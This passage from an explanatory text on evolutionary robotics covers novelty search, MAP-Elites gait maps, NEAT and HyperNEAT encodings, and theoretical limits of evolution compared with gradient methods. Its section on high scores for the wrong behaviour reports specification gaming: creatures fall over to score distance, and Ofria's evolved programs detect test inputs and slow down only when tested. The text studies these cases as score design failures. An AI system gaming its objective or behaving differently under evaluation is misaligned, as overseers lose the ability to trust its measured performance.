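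There is no general rule for ordering the stages. Matteini also reports an experiment with two conflicting tasks, climbing a gradient and avoiding rough ground, in which robots could do better if they learned the harder one first. A designer may therefore have to try several orders, each of which requires another evolutionary run.

Designers can also divide the controller into several networks. Duarte, who later led the work on the Lisbon boats, did this for a rescue task in which a robot had to leave a room full of obstacles, find its way through a maze by remembering a sequence of lights, and bring another robot back. The team evolved four networks for basic behaviours and three more to decide which one should be active. Of 24 attempts, 22 solved the task. The team had worked out the division by hand and written a detailed behavioural score for the network at the top.

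A person can also replace the formula by watching the robots and picking the best, as researchers did for the six-legged walker that Cliff and colleagues knew of in 1993. The person doesn't have to define good walking in numbers, but watching takes time. The 8,000 trials of the 1994 corridor run, at 24 seconds each, would take 53 hours to watch.

Competition needs less human work, since the task gets harder whenever the opponents improve. Nelson and Grant evolved teams of robots that searched a maze for each other's home marker. A controller gained 1.5 points for a win and lost 0.5 for a draw and 1 for a defeat. Early on, no controller could win, so until one did, the computer scored them mainly on distance travelled. After 450 generations, the best controllers could compete with ones people had written for the same game. But competition doesn't guarantee steady progress. In an experiment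 with predators and prey on real robots, both sides became competent within about 25 generations and then cycled between getting better and worse.

In all of these methods, people do some of the work that evolution was supposed to do. That may be worthwhile for an engineer who wants a working robot, but stages and subtasks are hard to plan for a task that nobody knows how to solve.

### Searching for something new

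Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, proposed leaving the goal out of the score. Their method, novelty search, rewards a controller for behaving differently from those that came before it. It works like this:

1. The computer runs each controller and records a short description of what the robot did. In a maze, this could be just the place where it stopped.
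2. It compares this description with those of the current population and an archive of earlier robots, and finds the *k* most similar ones.
3. The controller's score is its average distance from those *k* neighbours.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the description goes into the archive, so that the search doesn't keep returning to old behaviours.
5. The controllers with the highest scores become parents, and the cycle repeats.

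In symbols, the novelty of a behaviour *x* is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours. The computer also checks whether a robot has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

In the maze described above, the first robot to end up against the wall scores well. After a few more have stopped there, the next one to do so scores almost nothing, but the first to reach the door scores highly. Its offspring then start from a controller that can find the door.

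There are far fewer behaviours to try than controllers, because very many different networks stop a robot in the same place. Lehman and Stanley also used NEAT, an algorithm the Lisbon team later used for its boats. It starts with small networks and gradually enlarges them, so the search tends to try simple behaviours first.

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reports their main tests of novelty search. A simulated robot that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal had to get through mazes with misleading dead ends. Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with scoring robots by how close to the goal they stopped, and with choosing parents at random. Each run in the two enclosed mazes had up to 250,000 trials.

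| | Novelty search | Score for closeness | Random choice of parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs that succeeded | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average trials needed | 18,274 | 56,334 | not given |
| Hard maze, runs that succeeded | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. The novelty runs used the same algorithm and settings as the goal-based runs, so the difference in their results came from the score.

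The last row shows how much novelty search depended on the walls. In a closed maze, a robot soon has to steer better to reach anywhere new. With two walls missing, it could drive out into empty space and stop in a slightly different spot each time, which earned high scores without navigating well.

The second test used a simulated pair of legs with motorised knees and hips, and the hips could swing both forwards and sideways. The controller's only inputs were two sensors that registered whether each foot was on the ground. One score rewarded distance from the start, while novelty search compared robots by the position of their centre of mass at each second of a 15-second trial. Over 50 runs of each method, the robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for those selected for distance. The best robot from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best one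 selected for distance covered 6.8 metres.

Lehman and Stanley attribute the difference to the start of the search, when every robot falls over. A distance score favours the robots that fall furthest forward. A robot that swings its legs rhythmically but falls sooner scores lower, even though walking needs a rhythm. Novelty search rewards different ways of falling until it runs out of them, and then only robots that stay up for longer can do something new. In line with this, 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the distance runs produced robots that took fewer than four steps.

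The mazes show that deception can ruin a search, but Lehman and Stanley designed them to be deceptive, so the results are little evidence of how common the problem is. The walking robots are better evidence, because nobody designed their task to be deceptive. But their average of 4 metres in 15 seconds is slow, and the experiment didn't include the staged tasks or built-in rhythms that other researchers use to make walking easier. Lehman and Stanley warned against concluding that novelty search is simply better. They suggested using it to find a rough solution, then using an ordinary score to improve that solution.

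*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues more broadly that the more ambitious a goal is, the less information a score for approaching it will provide. This fits the maze and the peg task, and it would explain why a method that worked for driving round a corridor didn't lead step by step to a household robot. The claim is hard to test, though, because people can usually think of a better score once they have seen a solution.

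### A map of gaits for a damaged robot

Novelty search can score a slow new gait as highly as a fast one. Quality diversity methods look for many solutions that behave differently and are also good. One of them, MAP-Elites, keeps a grid in which each cell holds the best controller found so far for one type of behaviour. It repeatedly makes a changed copy of a stored controller, runs it, and finds the cell for its behaviour. If that cell is empty or holds a worse controller, MAP-Elites stores the copy there.

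A new gait therefore competes only with gaits of its own type. An odd, slow gait can survive as long as it's the best of its type, and its offspring may do well in another cell. This makes deception less of a problem while still using the information in the score.

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used such a grid to help a real six-legged robot cope with injuries. The robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers described each gait. The researchers classified gaits by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, at five levels from 0 to 100%. This gave 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. Evolution filled about 13,000 of them, keeping the fastest gait it found for each. This search was done in simulation before the real robot walked, and took 20 million trials and about two weeks on one computer, according to the team's *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like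 animals" (Nature cover)*.

The simulated robot was intact, and the researchers didn't try to predict any particular injury. When the real robot was damaged and slowed down, it used the map as follows:

1. The computer picks a gait that should be fast according to the map.
2. The robot tries it for a few seconds and measures its speed with an onboard camera.
3. A statistical model corrects the prediction for this gait, and also adjusts the predictions for similar gaits.
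4. The computer picks another gait, favouring those with high or uncertain predictions, and stops once a gait has reached at least 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

If a gait that relies on the left middle leg fails, for example, the model lowers its predictions for other gaits that use that leg in the same way, so one trial can rule out a whole family of gaits. This robot never diagnosed the damage, unlike the Cornell robot of 2006, which worked out how its body had changed before it looked for a new gait.

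Cully and colleagues repeated the experiment 40 times for each condition and compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait. They report median speeds for their method.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found with the map |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
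| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

In the four cases of damage, the robot typically needed 8 real trials and 66 seconds to recover. About one attempt in twenty took longer than 134 seconds, so the "less than two minutes" in the paper's abstract is true of most recoveries. The team also tested a robotic arm with 14 kinds of joint damage, which usually recovered in under 30 seconds.

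The hand-designed gait could not adapt, so beating it after an injury isn't very surprising. It is more telling that the same kind of statistical search didn't find a working gait when the researchers ran it directly on the 36 numbers, without the map. Those numbers allow about 10⁴⁷ combinations, almost all useless, whereas the map contained 13,000 that had at least worked in simulation.

The search used blind variation in simulation, where it could easily run 20 million trials. Trials on the real robot were harder to repeat, so the computer chose each one by predicting what would work. This is one of the field's best results on real hardware, although the task was narrow. All the gaits in the map were ways of walking forward, so the map could help the robot walk again but not climb stairs or open a door.

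### Who decides what counts as different

Someone has to choose how to describe behaviour, and critics can fairly object that this lets the designer's knowledge back in. A designer who describes a maze robot by where it stops has already decided that location is what matters. The search would probably have failed if the robot had been described by how often it turned left. Lehman and Stanley accept that the measure has to suit the task.

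One reply is that the choice of how to describe behavior doesn't have to be very good. In the hard maze, Lehman and Stanley tried recording the robot's position up to 200 times per trial instead of once. The search did about as well as before, even with descriptions of 400 numbers. They also divided the maze into squares and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Even with only 16 squares, novelty search solved the maze, though it took about three times as many trials. It did much worse when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, succeeding in 11 of 40 runs. A robot in a dead end then looked the same as one at an equal distance on the right path.

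Cully and colleagues went further and built the description from six measures picked at random from a list of 63. The robot recovered about as well as it did with the measures they had chosen themselves. This is the best evidence that the method doesn't depend on a clever choice of measures, although people had still put together the list.

Delarboulas, Schoenauer and Sebag (2010), in *Open-Ended Evolutionary Robotics*, tried to do without a human description. Their program groups a robot's sensor and motor readings into a few hundred states and rewards the robot for dividing its time among many of them. If *p*ᵢ is the share of time spent in state *i*, the score is

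F = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A robot that spends a quarter of its time in each of four states scores 1.39, using natural logarithms. One that spends 97% of its time in one state and 1% in each of the others scores 0.17.

They tested this in Lehman and Stanley's two mazes, measuring how much of the maze the robots visited. In the medium maze, the 100 best controllers from novelty search visited 21% of the squares at least ten times, compared with 13% for those selected by the new score. But across all the robots in the runs, the new score was ahead, 55% to 49%. The method depends on what the robot can sense. In an open space all the readings are alike, so there is nothing to reward, and a camera produces so much data that someone would first have to reduce it.

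These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. The designer still contributes knowledge, though often knowledge that is easier to get. For example, it is much easier to know that position matters in a maze than to know the way through it.

Choosing measures is harder for general tasks. A robot clearing a kitchen table could behave in countless ways, and most of them, such as different ways of dropping plates, are useless. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of measures. With five levels each, six measures make 15,625 cells and twelve make about 244 million, more than ten times the number of trials that Cully and colleagues ran to fill their grid.

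### High scores for the wrong behaviour

A score can also guide the search smoothly to behavior nobody wanted. This can happen even in a perfectly accurate simulator, because the fault is in the formula. Delarboulas and colleagues saw this risk in their own score, which a robot could raise by dancing in front of a wall because its sensor readings would keep changing.

The best-known collection of real cases is *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), to which Lehman, Clune, Misevic and many other researchers contributed stories from their own work. In one, Sims wanted creatures that could travel quickly over land, but some evolved into tall, rigid towers that covered a good distance in a short trial by falling over. He fixed this by letting each body settle before measurement began. Nelson and colleagues describe another team that added a settling period for the same reason.

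Peter Krčah had similar trouble with jumping. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some became tall towers that never moved. He then measured how high the block that started nearest the ground got. The scores improved enormously, but the winners toppled over instead of jumping. They had a heavy top on a long, thin pole, and as they fell, the foot of the pole swung up into the air.

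The collection also includes the six-legged robot. One cell in Cully and colleagues' grid was for gaits in which the feet touched the ground 0% of the time, and they assumed it would stay empty. Evolution filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and crawled on its elbows. This did no harm because the aim was to collect unusual gaits, but it would have been a failure if the aim had been to make the robot jump.

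In the most elaborate case, Charles Ofria was working with small computer programs that copied themselves and mutated. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so he tested every mutant separately and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then rose again. The test always used the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. They passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else. After Ofria made the test inputs as random as the normal ones, programs evolved that used their faster method only some of the time, and some of these passed the test by chance and spread.

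Selection kept whatever scored well, and the score measured something other than what the researcher had in mind. None of these programs or creatures was trying to cheat.

The stories are first-hand accounts, and the people who compiled them checked the facts. The accounts show that this kind of failure has happened to experienced researchers with very different systems. The collection can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because it doesn't count the runs in which a simple score produced what the researcher wanted. People also remember and submit the funniest cases, which probably makes such failures look more common and more ingenious than they are.

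There is also a bias in the other direction. Most of these researchers found the problem by watching the creatures or noticing an implausible number, so the anecdotes may leave out robots that got a believable score in the wrong way.

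## Encoding: what a random change can reach

Selection can only keep what mutation and crossover produce. Even a fitness function that ranked every candidate correctly would help little if good candidates almost never appeared. How often they appear depends largely on the encoding, the rule that turns a genotype into a robot's controller or body.

In a direct encoding, each gene sets one part of the result. Khepera's corridor controller worked this way, with a separate number for every connection. In an indirect encoding, the genotype contains rules, and the computer can apply the same rule in many places. Sims's graphs were indirect, so one mutation to a "leg" node could change eight legs.

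### One rule for six legs

Suppose a six-legged robot has three motors per leg, and two numbers describe how far and when each motor swings. A direct encoding needs 6 numbers for each leg, or 36 for the whole robot. An indirect encoding could use 11 numbers, with 6 shared by all the legs and 5 delays that set when each of the other legs steps relative to the first.

Suppose each number has a one-in-20 chance of mutating, and half of all mutations go in the useful direction. A given useful change then appears in one offspring in 40. The table shows how often a single offspring has all the changes it needs.

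| | Each leg encoded separately | One rule used six times |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the genotype | 36 | 11 |
| All six feet lift higher | 1 in 4.1 billion | 1 in 40 |
| Only the left middle foot lifts higher | 1 in 40 | never |

The figure of 4.1 billion (40⁶) assumes that all six changes have to occur in the same offspring. If lifting each foot higher helped a little by itself, selection could keep the changes one at a time, and it would take about 100 offspring on average. But a robot that lifts one foot higher than the others may lurch, and then the direct encoding has no easy way to reach all six changes. Clune, Stanley and colleagues write in *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* (2011) that many researchers reported this kind of trouble. Evolution could find a controller for one leg but made no progress with many legs at once. A common solution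 was to evolve one leg's controller and copy it to the rest, in line with Brooks's advice to use a robot's symmetry.

The last row shows the drawback of a shared rule, which can't give the left middle leg its own movement if damage makes that necessary.

Two robots that walk equally well can differ in evolvability, which is how readily random changes to a genotype produce useful new behaviour. Evolvability depends on the task as well as the encoding, since the shared rule is more evolvable for an intact robot and less so for a damaged one. Douglas Lenat found a similar property in computer programs, where random edits were often useful only when the programming language suited the subject.

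### NEAT: networks that start small

NEAT, the algorithm behind the Lisbon boats, uses a direct encoding that can grow. Stanley and Miikkulainen designed it partly to make crossover work between networks with different wiring (*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, 2002).

Crossover can lose a unit that a network needs, even when both parents have the same wiring. Suppose two networks each have hidden units A, B and C that do the same three jobs, but one genotype lists them as A, B, C and the other as C, B, A. Swapping the last units can produce A, B, A, which lacks C. Three units can appear in 6 orders, and ten units in more than 3.6 million.

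NEAT works as follows:

1. Every network starts with its inputs connected directly to its outputs and no hidden units.
2. Mutations change the strengths of connections, add a connection, or add a unit in the middle of an existing connection. If the old connection had a strength of 0.7, the one into the new unit gets 1 and the one out of it gets 0.7, so the network's behaviour changes only slightly at first.
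3. Each new connection gets the next number from a counter shared by the whole population, and its descendants keep that number. This is its historical marking.
4. When two networks mate, the computer lines up the connections with the same markings and picks each one from either parent at random. Connections that only one parent has come from the fitter parent.
5. The computer groups similar networks into species, and networks compete mainly within their own species.

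The markings also make it easy to measure similarity. For small networks, the distance between two of them comes to

δ = U + 0.4W

where U is the number of connections that only one of them has, and W is the average difference in strength between the connections they share. In most of the experiments, a network more than 3 away from a species' representative did not belong to that species. Three unmatched connections and an average difference of 0.5 give 3.2, which is just enough to separate them.

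Dividing networks into species gives new wiring time to improve. A new connection usually lowers fitness until evolution has tuned its strength, just as a new body does badly with its parent's controller. NEAT therefore gives each species offspring in proportion to its average fitness, regardless of its size. A species of 30 networks with an average fitness of 60 would get five times as many offspring as a new species of 4 with an average of 12. If every network reproduced in proportion to its own fitness, the larger species would get nearly 38 times as many.

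Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on a simulated cart with two hinged poles, one ten times as long as the other. The network had to keep both poles up by pushing the cart back and forth along a short track. In the harder version it received no information about speed, so it needed some memory to work out which way the poles were falling. These are average results from 20 runs of each method:

| Method | Encoding | Wiring | Trials needed |
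|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular Encoding | indirect | evolves | 840,000 |
| Enforced Subpopulations | direct | fixed during each attempt | 169,466 |
| NEAT | direct | evolves | 33,184 |

The indirect encoding needed 25 times as many trials as NEAT. It also used a much larger population, so the encoding may not fully explain the difference, but the result shows that an indirect encoding isn't automatically better. Stanley and Miikkulainen had avoided indirect encoding in NEAT because it could unpredictably push the search toward poor designs. NEAT outperformed the method with fixed wiring mainly because it didn't get stuck. The fixed-wiring method had to restart about four times per solution, and without those restarts the two were about equally fast.

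They also tested NEAT with parts removed on the easier version of the task, where the complete algorithm needed 3,600 trials. Without crossover it needed 5,557, so crossover helped once the genes lined up, much as it did for bodies that shared a controller. Starting from random networks with up to ten hidden units raised the figure to 23,033. When they gave every network ten hidden units and prevented growth, 80% of the runs failed. Starting small mattered a great deal on this task, probably because there were fewer numbers to get right.

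### Why genotypes should grow slowly

The Sussex group planned to lengthen genotypes only in small steps because of a theoretical argument by one of its members, Inman Harvey. In *Species Adaptation Genetic Algorithms* (1992), Harvey noted that Holland's theory of useful fragments applied only to genotypes of fixed length. A fixed length also limits in advance how complex a robot can become. Harvey argued that if genotypes can grow, a population's genotypes will eventually be nearly equal in length, and that this length can increase only slowly.

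His argument rests on epistasis, where the effect of one gene depends on others. Suppose each new gene has a 20% chance of breaking a working controller. Adding one gene leaves 80% of the offspring working, but adding 20 at once leaves about 1%. The rest have lost what earlier selection achieved and are little better than random genotypes. Cliff and colleagues point out that the safe step size depends on how quickly fitness changes between similar genotypes.

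Harvey's web page *FAQ SAGA* gives the practical motive. He thought evolving a very complex machine would take too long for researchers to start from a random population for every project. They would have to take a population that could do one task and evolve it further for the next.

NEAT also grows networks by small additions. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* describes the benefit: complex strategies elaborate on simpler ones and are likely to keep the simpler ones' abilities. This makes long-term growth possible but doesn't guarantee it. NEAT's networks for the easier pole task had at most four hidden units, which was all the task required. Harvey's plan would need a long series of tasks, each within reach of a robot that could do the one before.

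### HyperNEAT: wiring from a geometric pattern

HyperNEAT combines NEAT with an indirect encoding. It places the controller's neurons at points on a grid. NEAT then evolves a second, smaller network that takes the coordinates of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The computer builds the controller by running this second network on each pair of neurons to be connected.

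The units of the second network calculate functions chosen for the patterns they make. A sine wave repeats, for example, and a Gaussian (a bell-shaped curve) is symmetrical. Imagine a four-legged robot whose sensors connect directly to its motors, with one row of the grid per leg. Let y₁ be the sensor's row and y₂ the motor's row, and suppose the second network calculates

strength = exp(−4(y₁ − y₂)²)

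Connections within a leg then have a strength of 1, and those between neighbouring rows only 0.02, so each leg mostly controls itself. If a mutation changes the 4 to a 1, the strength between neighbouring rows rises to 0.37. That single change links all four legs, which would take many separate mutations with a direct encoding.

Clune and colleagues tried this on a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints. The controller had 800 connections, and some of the best genotypes described them with only 26 links between 9 units. Over 50 runs of each method, HyperNEAT's robots went further in six seconds than those evolved with NEAT or with a simpler direct encoding. All of HyperNEAT's best gaits were coordinated, usually with all four legs moving together, or three moving together and the fourth moving the opposite way. Most of the directly encoded robots flailed and tripped. When the researchers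 removed the time limit, only HyperNEAT's robots kept going for more than six seconds on average.

The team also measured evolvability by comparing more than a million mutated offspring per method with their parents. With HyperNEAT, 5.8% of offspring scored over 20 times as high as their parents, against 0.35% and 0.21% with the two direct encodings. HyperNEAT also produced more offspring that scored far worse than their parents.

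A 20-fold increase in fitness could come from a small increase in distance, because fitness was 2 to the power of the squared distance. If a robot had covered 5 units, its offspring needed to cover only 5.4 to score 20 times as high. If the parent had covered 2 units, the offspring needed 2.9, a much larger relative improvement. HyperNEAT's robots were generally faster, so the formula may account for some of its lead.

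### A slightly uneven robot

Clune and colleagues then made the robot less regular by giving some joints a constant error of up to 2.5 degrees in either direction, the sort of flaw that manufacturing can cause. They also tested HybrID, which evolves a controller with HyperNEAT and then switches to a direct encoding to adjust individual connections.

| Joints with an error | Better of HyperNEAT and direct encoding | HybrID's gain over HyperNEAT |
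|---|---|---|
| 0 | HyperNEAT | 5% |
| 1 | HyperNEAT | 10% |
| 4 | no clear difference | 27% |
| 8 | direct | 64% |
| 12 | direct | 44% |

With 8 or 12 faulty joints, the direct encodings did better than HyperNEAT, although in each case the difference was statistically significant for at most one of them. A simpler test, in which the task was to match a list of connection strengths that were 90% identical, shows the reason. HyperNEAT soon set every connection to the common value, then failed to correct the other 10% over hundreds of generations. HybrID's gains suggest that HyperNEAT had found a good overall pattern for the robots but couldn't make exceptions to it.

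Real robots are always somewhat irregular, and Lee, Yosinski and colleagues acknowledge in *Evolving Gaits for Physical Robots with the HyperNEAT Generative Encoding* (2013) that the first gaits HyperNEAT evolved directly on a physical robot were unimpressive. They got much better results by evolving the gaits in simulation and then moving them to the robot. The encoding was the same both times, so it can't have been the main obstacle.

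### Bodies grown from a single unit

HyperNEAT gives each neuron its coordinates, whereas the cells of an embryo get their positions from chemical signals. In 2001 Josh Bongard and Rolf Pfeifer simulated something closer to the growth of an embryo. Each robot began as a single ball-shaped unit containing a set of genes. Active genes released simulated chemicals that spread through the body and switched other genes on or off. Some chemicals made a unit grow, and a unit that grew large enough split in two. Other chemicals shaped the neural network that developed along with the body.

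Bongard and Pfeifer selected the grown robots for simple tasks in simulation, such as pushing a large block. Some of the evolved bodies had repeated parts, although the encoding, unlike Sims's graphs, had no instruction to repeat a part. Bodies with more units didn't need longer genotypes. Evolution therefore had more freedom to produce its own regularities, but people had still designed the chemistry. The tasks were also no harder than those of other co-design experiments.

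### Whether a better encoding is the missing ingredient

One explanation for the field's narrow results is that the loop of variation and selection was sound but the encodings were poor. The best argument for this comes from biology. About 25,000 genes hold the information for building the trillions of cells in a human body, and the developmental process that turns them into a body also evolved. Lineages in which mutations more often produced a workable animal presumably had an advantage over time. Evolutionary roboticists copied mutation and selection, but they usually wrote the encoding themselves and kept it fixed. Their results would then be weak evidence about evolution with an encoding that improves, where mutations would still be random but a growing share of them would be useful.

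Some experiments support this. *Evolving Better Representations Through Selective Genome Growth* added genes with random effects and kept only those that raised fitness when they first appeared. The resulting genotypes had less epistasis and adapted better, but the test was on an abstract mathematical problem, not a robot. In *Evolving Controller Symmetry for Multilegged Robots*, Valsalam and Miikkulainen let evolution choose the symmetry of a controller for a four-legged robot with knees, and it produced regular trots. One hand-designed symmetry made all the legs move together, and the robot hardly got anywhere.

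But people chose most of the regularities in the encodings that worked. Clune and colleagues put each leg's neurons in one row of the grid, selected functions that produce symmetry and repetition, and supplied a rhythm whose speed they had tuned by trial and error. Gaits in which the legs on each side moved together appeared only when those legs had neighbouring rows. The researchers knew that legs come in similar sets and that walking is rhythmic, but it is much less clear what the equivalent knowledge would be for clearing a kitchen table.

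Engineers who train networks with gradients also build in regularities. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small set of connection strengths all over an image. Since reusing numbers helps both gradient training and evolution, it can't by itself explain why one would get further than the other.

Better evidence would come from an experiment that evolved the encoding on one group of tasks and then kept it fixed. With that encoding, ordinary mutation and selection would have to solve new tasks, with regularities that nobody had described in advance, in far fewer trials than with a hand-written encoding. The comparison would have to include the trials spent evolving the encoding. The advantage should also grow as the tasks become more general, because poor encodings are supposed to have held evolution back on general tasks. If the evolved encoding helped only with other kinds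 of walking, it would be no more general than a rule an engineer could have written.

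## Why blind variation is slow, and whether more computing power makes up for it

A better encoding raises the share of mutations that help, but evolution still has to run trials to identify them. The number of trials that blind variation needs therefore depends on how much information each trial provides. A short calculation gives this amount for the simplest kind of evolution.

### One bit per comparison

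Suppose a computer makes a randomly changed copy of a controller, compares the two scores and keeps the better one. The copy is either better or not, so the comparison provides at most one bit of information, like the answer to a yes-or-no question.

Suppose the controller has *n* weights, the numbers that set the strengths of its connections, and it works only if every weight is in the right one of 256 intervals. Picking one interval out of 256 takes 8 bits, because 2⁸ = 256. If each weight needs *b* bits, there are 2ⁿᵇ possible settings. Each comparison can rule out at most half of the remaining settings, so the search needs at least *n* × *b* comparisons. At 8 bits each, that means at least 160 comparisons for the 20 numbers in Khepera's corridor controller and 8 million for a million weights.

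Teytaud and Gelly (2006) proved a general version of this in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*. Their result covers every method that uses scores only to compare candidates, however much the method remembers or calculates between trials. It also covers methods that sometimes fail, but accepting a 50% chance of failure saves only one comparison.

The minimum assumes that both results are equally likely. If only one copy in 1,000 is an improvement, the result is predictably "not better" almost every time, so the average comparison provides about 0.011 bits. The search then needs nearly 90 times as many comparisons as the minimum.

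Larger populations don't change this much. There are fewer than 2⁸⁰ ways to choose a fixed number of survivors from 80 candidates, so selecting them still provides less than one bit per trial. A complete ranking of the 80 could provide almost five bits per trial. Teytaud and Gelly show that using the full ranking can beat the usual limit in some cases, but most evolutionary algorithms discard much of it.

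If the computer keeps only the winner, running trials in parallel speeds up the search much less than proportionally. Identifying the best of 1,000 candidates provides about 10 bits of information, so 1,000 robots working at once can search at most about 10 times as fast as one.

### Progress on a smooth bowl

The one-bit argument gives a minimum, and a real method may need far more. The easiest case to analyse is a round bowl, where a controller's error is the square of its distance from a single best setting. Arnold (2007), in *Foundations of Real-Valued Evolutionary Algorithms*, works out how fast a search with one parent and one mutated copy reaches the bottom.

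Suppose the controller has 100 weights and is a distance of 10 from the best setting. Each mutation adds a small random number to every weight. Most of this change is sideways, because typically only about a tenth of its length lies along the line to the best setting, and half the time that part points the wrong way. The sideways part also does harm, because it moves the controller farther from the best setting.

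The best mutations here change each weight by about 0.12, for a total length of about 1.2. Larger mutations rarely succeed, and smaller ones gain little even when they succeed. The sideways movement adds about 0.075 to the distance from the bottom, so the copy is an improvement only if it moves at least 0.075 in the right direction, which happens 27% of the time. If failures count as zero, an average trial shortens the distance by 0.02, or 0.2%.

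In general, the distance shrinks by a fraction of about 0.202/*n* per trial. Halving it takes

ln 2 × *n*/0.202 ≈ 3.4*n* trials.

The constant is accurate for large *n*, so the figures for small controllers are approximate. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017) reports a proof by Jägersküpper that the rate is proportional to 1/*n*. The mutations also have to get smaller as the search nears the optimum. Rechenberg's rule was to enlarge them when more than a fifth succeed and shrink them when fewer do.

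The table shows what one halving costs at Khepera's 29 seconds per trial and in an imaginary simulator that runs 1,000 trials per second.

| Weights | Trials to halve the distance | On a Khepera | In the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (corridor controller) | 69 | 33 minutes | under 0.1 seconds |
| 102 (homing controller) | 350 | 2.8 hours | 0.35 seconds |
| 1 million | 3.4 million | 3.2 years | 57 minutes |
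| 7 billion | 24 billion | 22,000 years | 9 months |

Halving the distance adds roughly one bit of precision to every weight. The method therefore uses 3.4 comparisons per bit where the theoretical minimum is one, so a better way of comparing parent and copy could make it at most 3.4 times as fast.

The real robot needed far more trials than this. Its best controllers completed laps after about 4,000, enough to halve the distance nearly 60 times on a bowl. The robot experiment used a different algorithm, its scores were noisy, and the true relation between weights and score was surely not a bowl.

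### What a gradient adds

A computer can calculate a neural network's gradient with backpropagation, which works backward from the output and takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. For a network with a million weights, the gradient contains a million numbers, while comparing two candidates provides one bit. On a round bowl, the gradient points straight away from the bottom, so one step of the right size in the opposite direction halves the distance to the bottom, however many weights there are.

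Random changes therefore lose the slight advantage that Schwefel calculated for them in 1965, which depended on having to estimate the gradient by measurement.

Real problems often look more like a long, narrow valley than a round bowl, and this slows both methods. *The Quantum Sphere* (Shir, 2026) analyses both on a function from laser optics. The guaranteed speed of gradient descent depends on the ratio between the steepest and shallowest curvature. Near the optimum, the speed of the random search depends on the shallowest curvature as a share of the total over all directions, so extra directions slow it down as well. If a function of a million weights curved 100 times as steeply along half of them as along the rest, gradient descent would need about 70 steps to halve the distance to the optimum in the shallow directions, while the random search would need something like 170 million trials.

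A robot's score depends on what happens in the physical world, though, and backpropagation can't calculate gradients through the robot's contact with a real floor or wall. Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem, because the computer can calculate exactly how each weight affects the robot's actions and needs trials only to find out how those actions affect the reward. For the Khepera robot, this means exploring two motor commands, however many weights its controller has.

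Exploring actions is also difficult, because a long trial contains many random actions and it is hard to tell which ones mattered. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical analysis that compares the two approaches. When exploring weights, the amount of exploration needed grows with the square of the number of weights. When exploring actions, it grows with the square of the number of action dimensions and the fourth power of the trial's length. Evolution can therefore have the advantage when the controller is small and the reward comes late.

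### Flat ground

The bowl is about the easiest case for evolution, because nearly half of all very small mutations help from any point on it, improvements add up, and there are no dead ends.

A plateau, by contrast, causes the bootstrap problem. Suppose a controller scores zero unless ten particular weights are each in the right tenth of their range. A random controller meets this condition once in 10¹⁰ trials, and every comparison before then is a tie, which provides no information. At 29 seconds per trial, the first success would take about 9,000 years.

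The simulator with 1,000 trials per second would need only about four months. But if 15 weights had to be right, it would need more than 30,000 years. A computer ten times as fast can handle ten times as many weights in the same time on a bowl, but only one more on this plateau. Such small gains may partly explain why faster computers did so little for the field in the decades after Sims.

Gradients don't solve this problem, because they are also zero on a plateau. With a deceptive score, each comparison does provide one bit of information, but it sends the search in the wrong direction.

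### What theorists have proved

Noise makes trials less informative even on a bowl. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, proved how much this costs any method that can run trials but has no access to gradients. After *T* trials, the remaining error on the hardest bowl-shaped problems is at least

*c* × σ × √(*n*/*T*)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and *c* is a constant. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many trials. With noisy gradients, the error falls in proportion to 1/*T*, so the same improvement takes only 10 times as many steps. Doubling the number of weights doubles the trials needed, and doubling the noise quadruples them.

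Without noise, the two kinds of method improve at similar rates, apart from a factor that depends on the number of weights. With noise, their rates differ because good candidates get closer in quality as the search advances, while the noise stays the same. Jamieson and colleagues also found that a method that uses only noisy comparisons can reduce its error at the same rate in *T* as the best possible method that uses the actual scores.

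These results apply to the hardest problems in a class and assume that all *n* weights matter. Teytaud and Fournier later tightened the limits for methods based on comparisons in *Lower bounds for evolution strategies using VC-dimension*. None of this work predicts how many trials a particular robot will need.

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked more broadly which behaviours can evolve in a reasonable time. In his theory, every situation has an ideal response, and a candidate's fitness is how closely its responses match the ideal on average. Each generation can try only a limited number of mutations and estimate their fitness from a limited number of experiences. A class of behaviours is evolvable if some process of this kind reliably gets close to the ideal using resources that grow as a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, rather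 than exponentially. This definition is narrower and more formal than the usual one in robotics.

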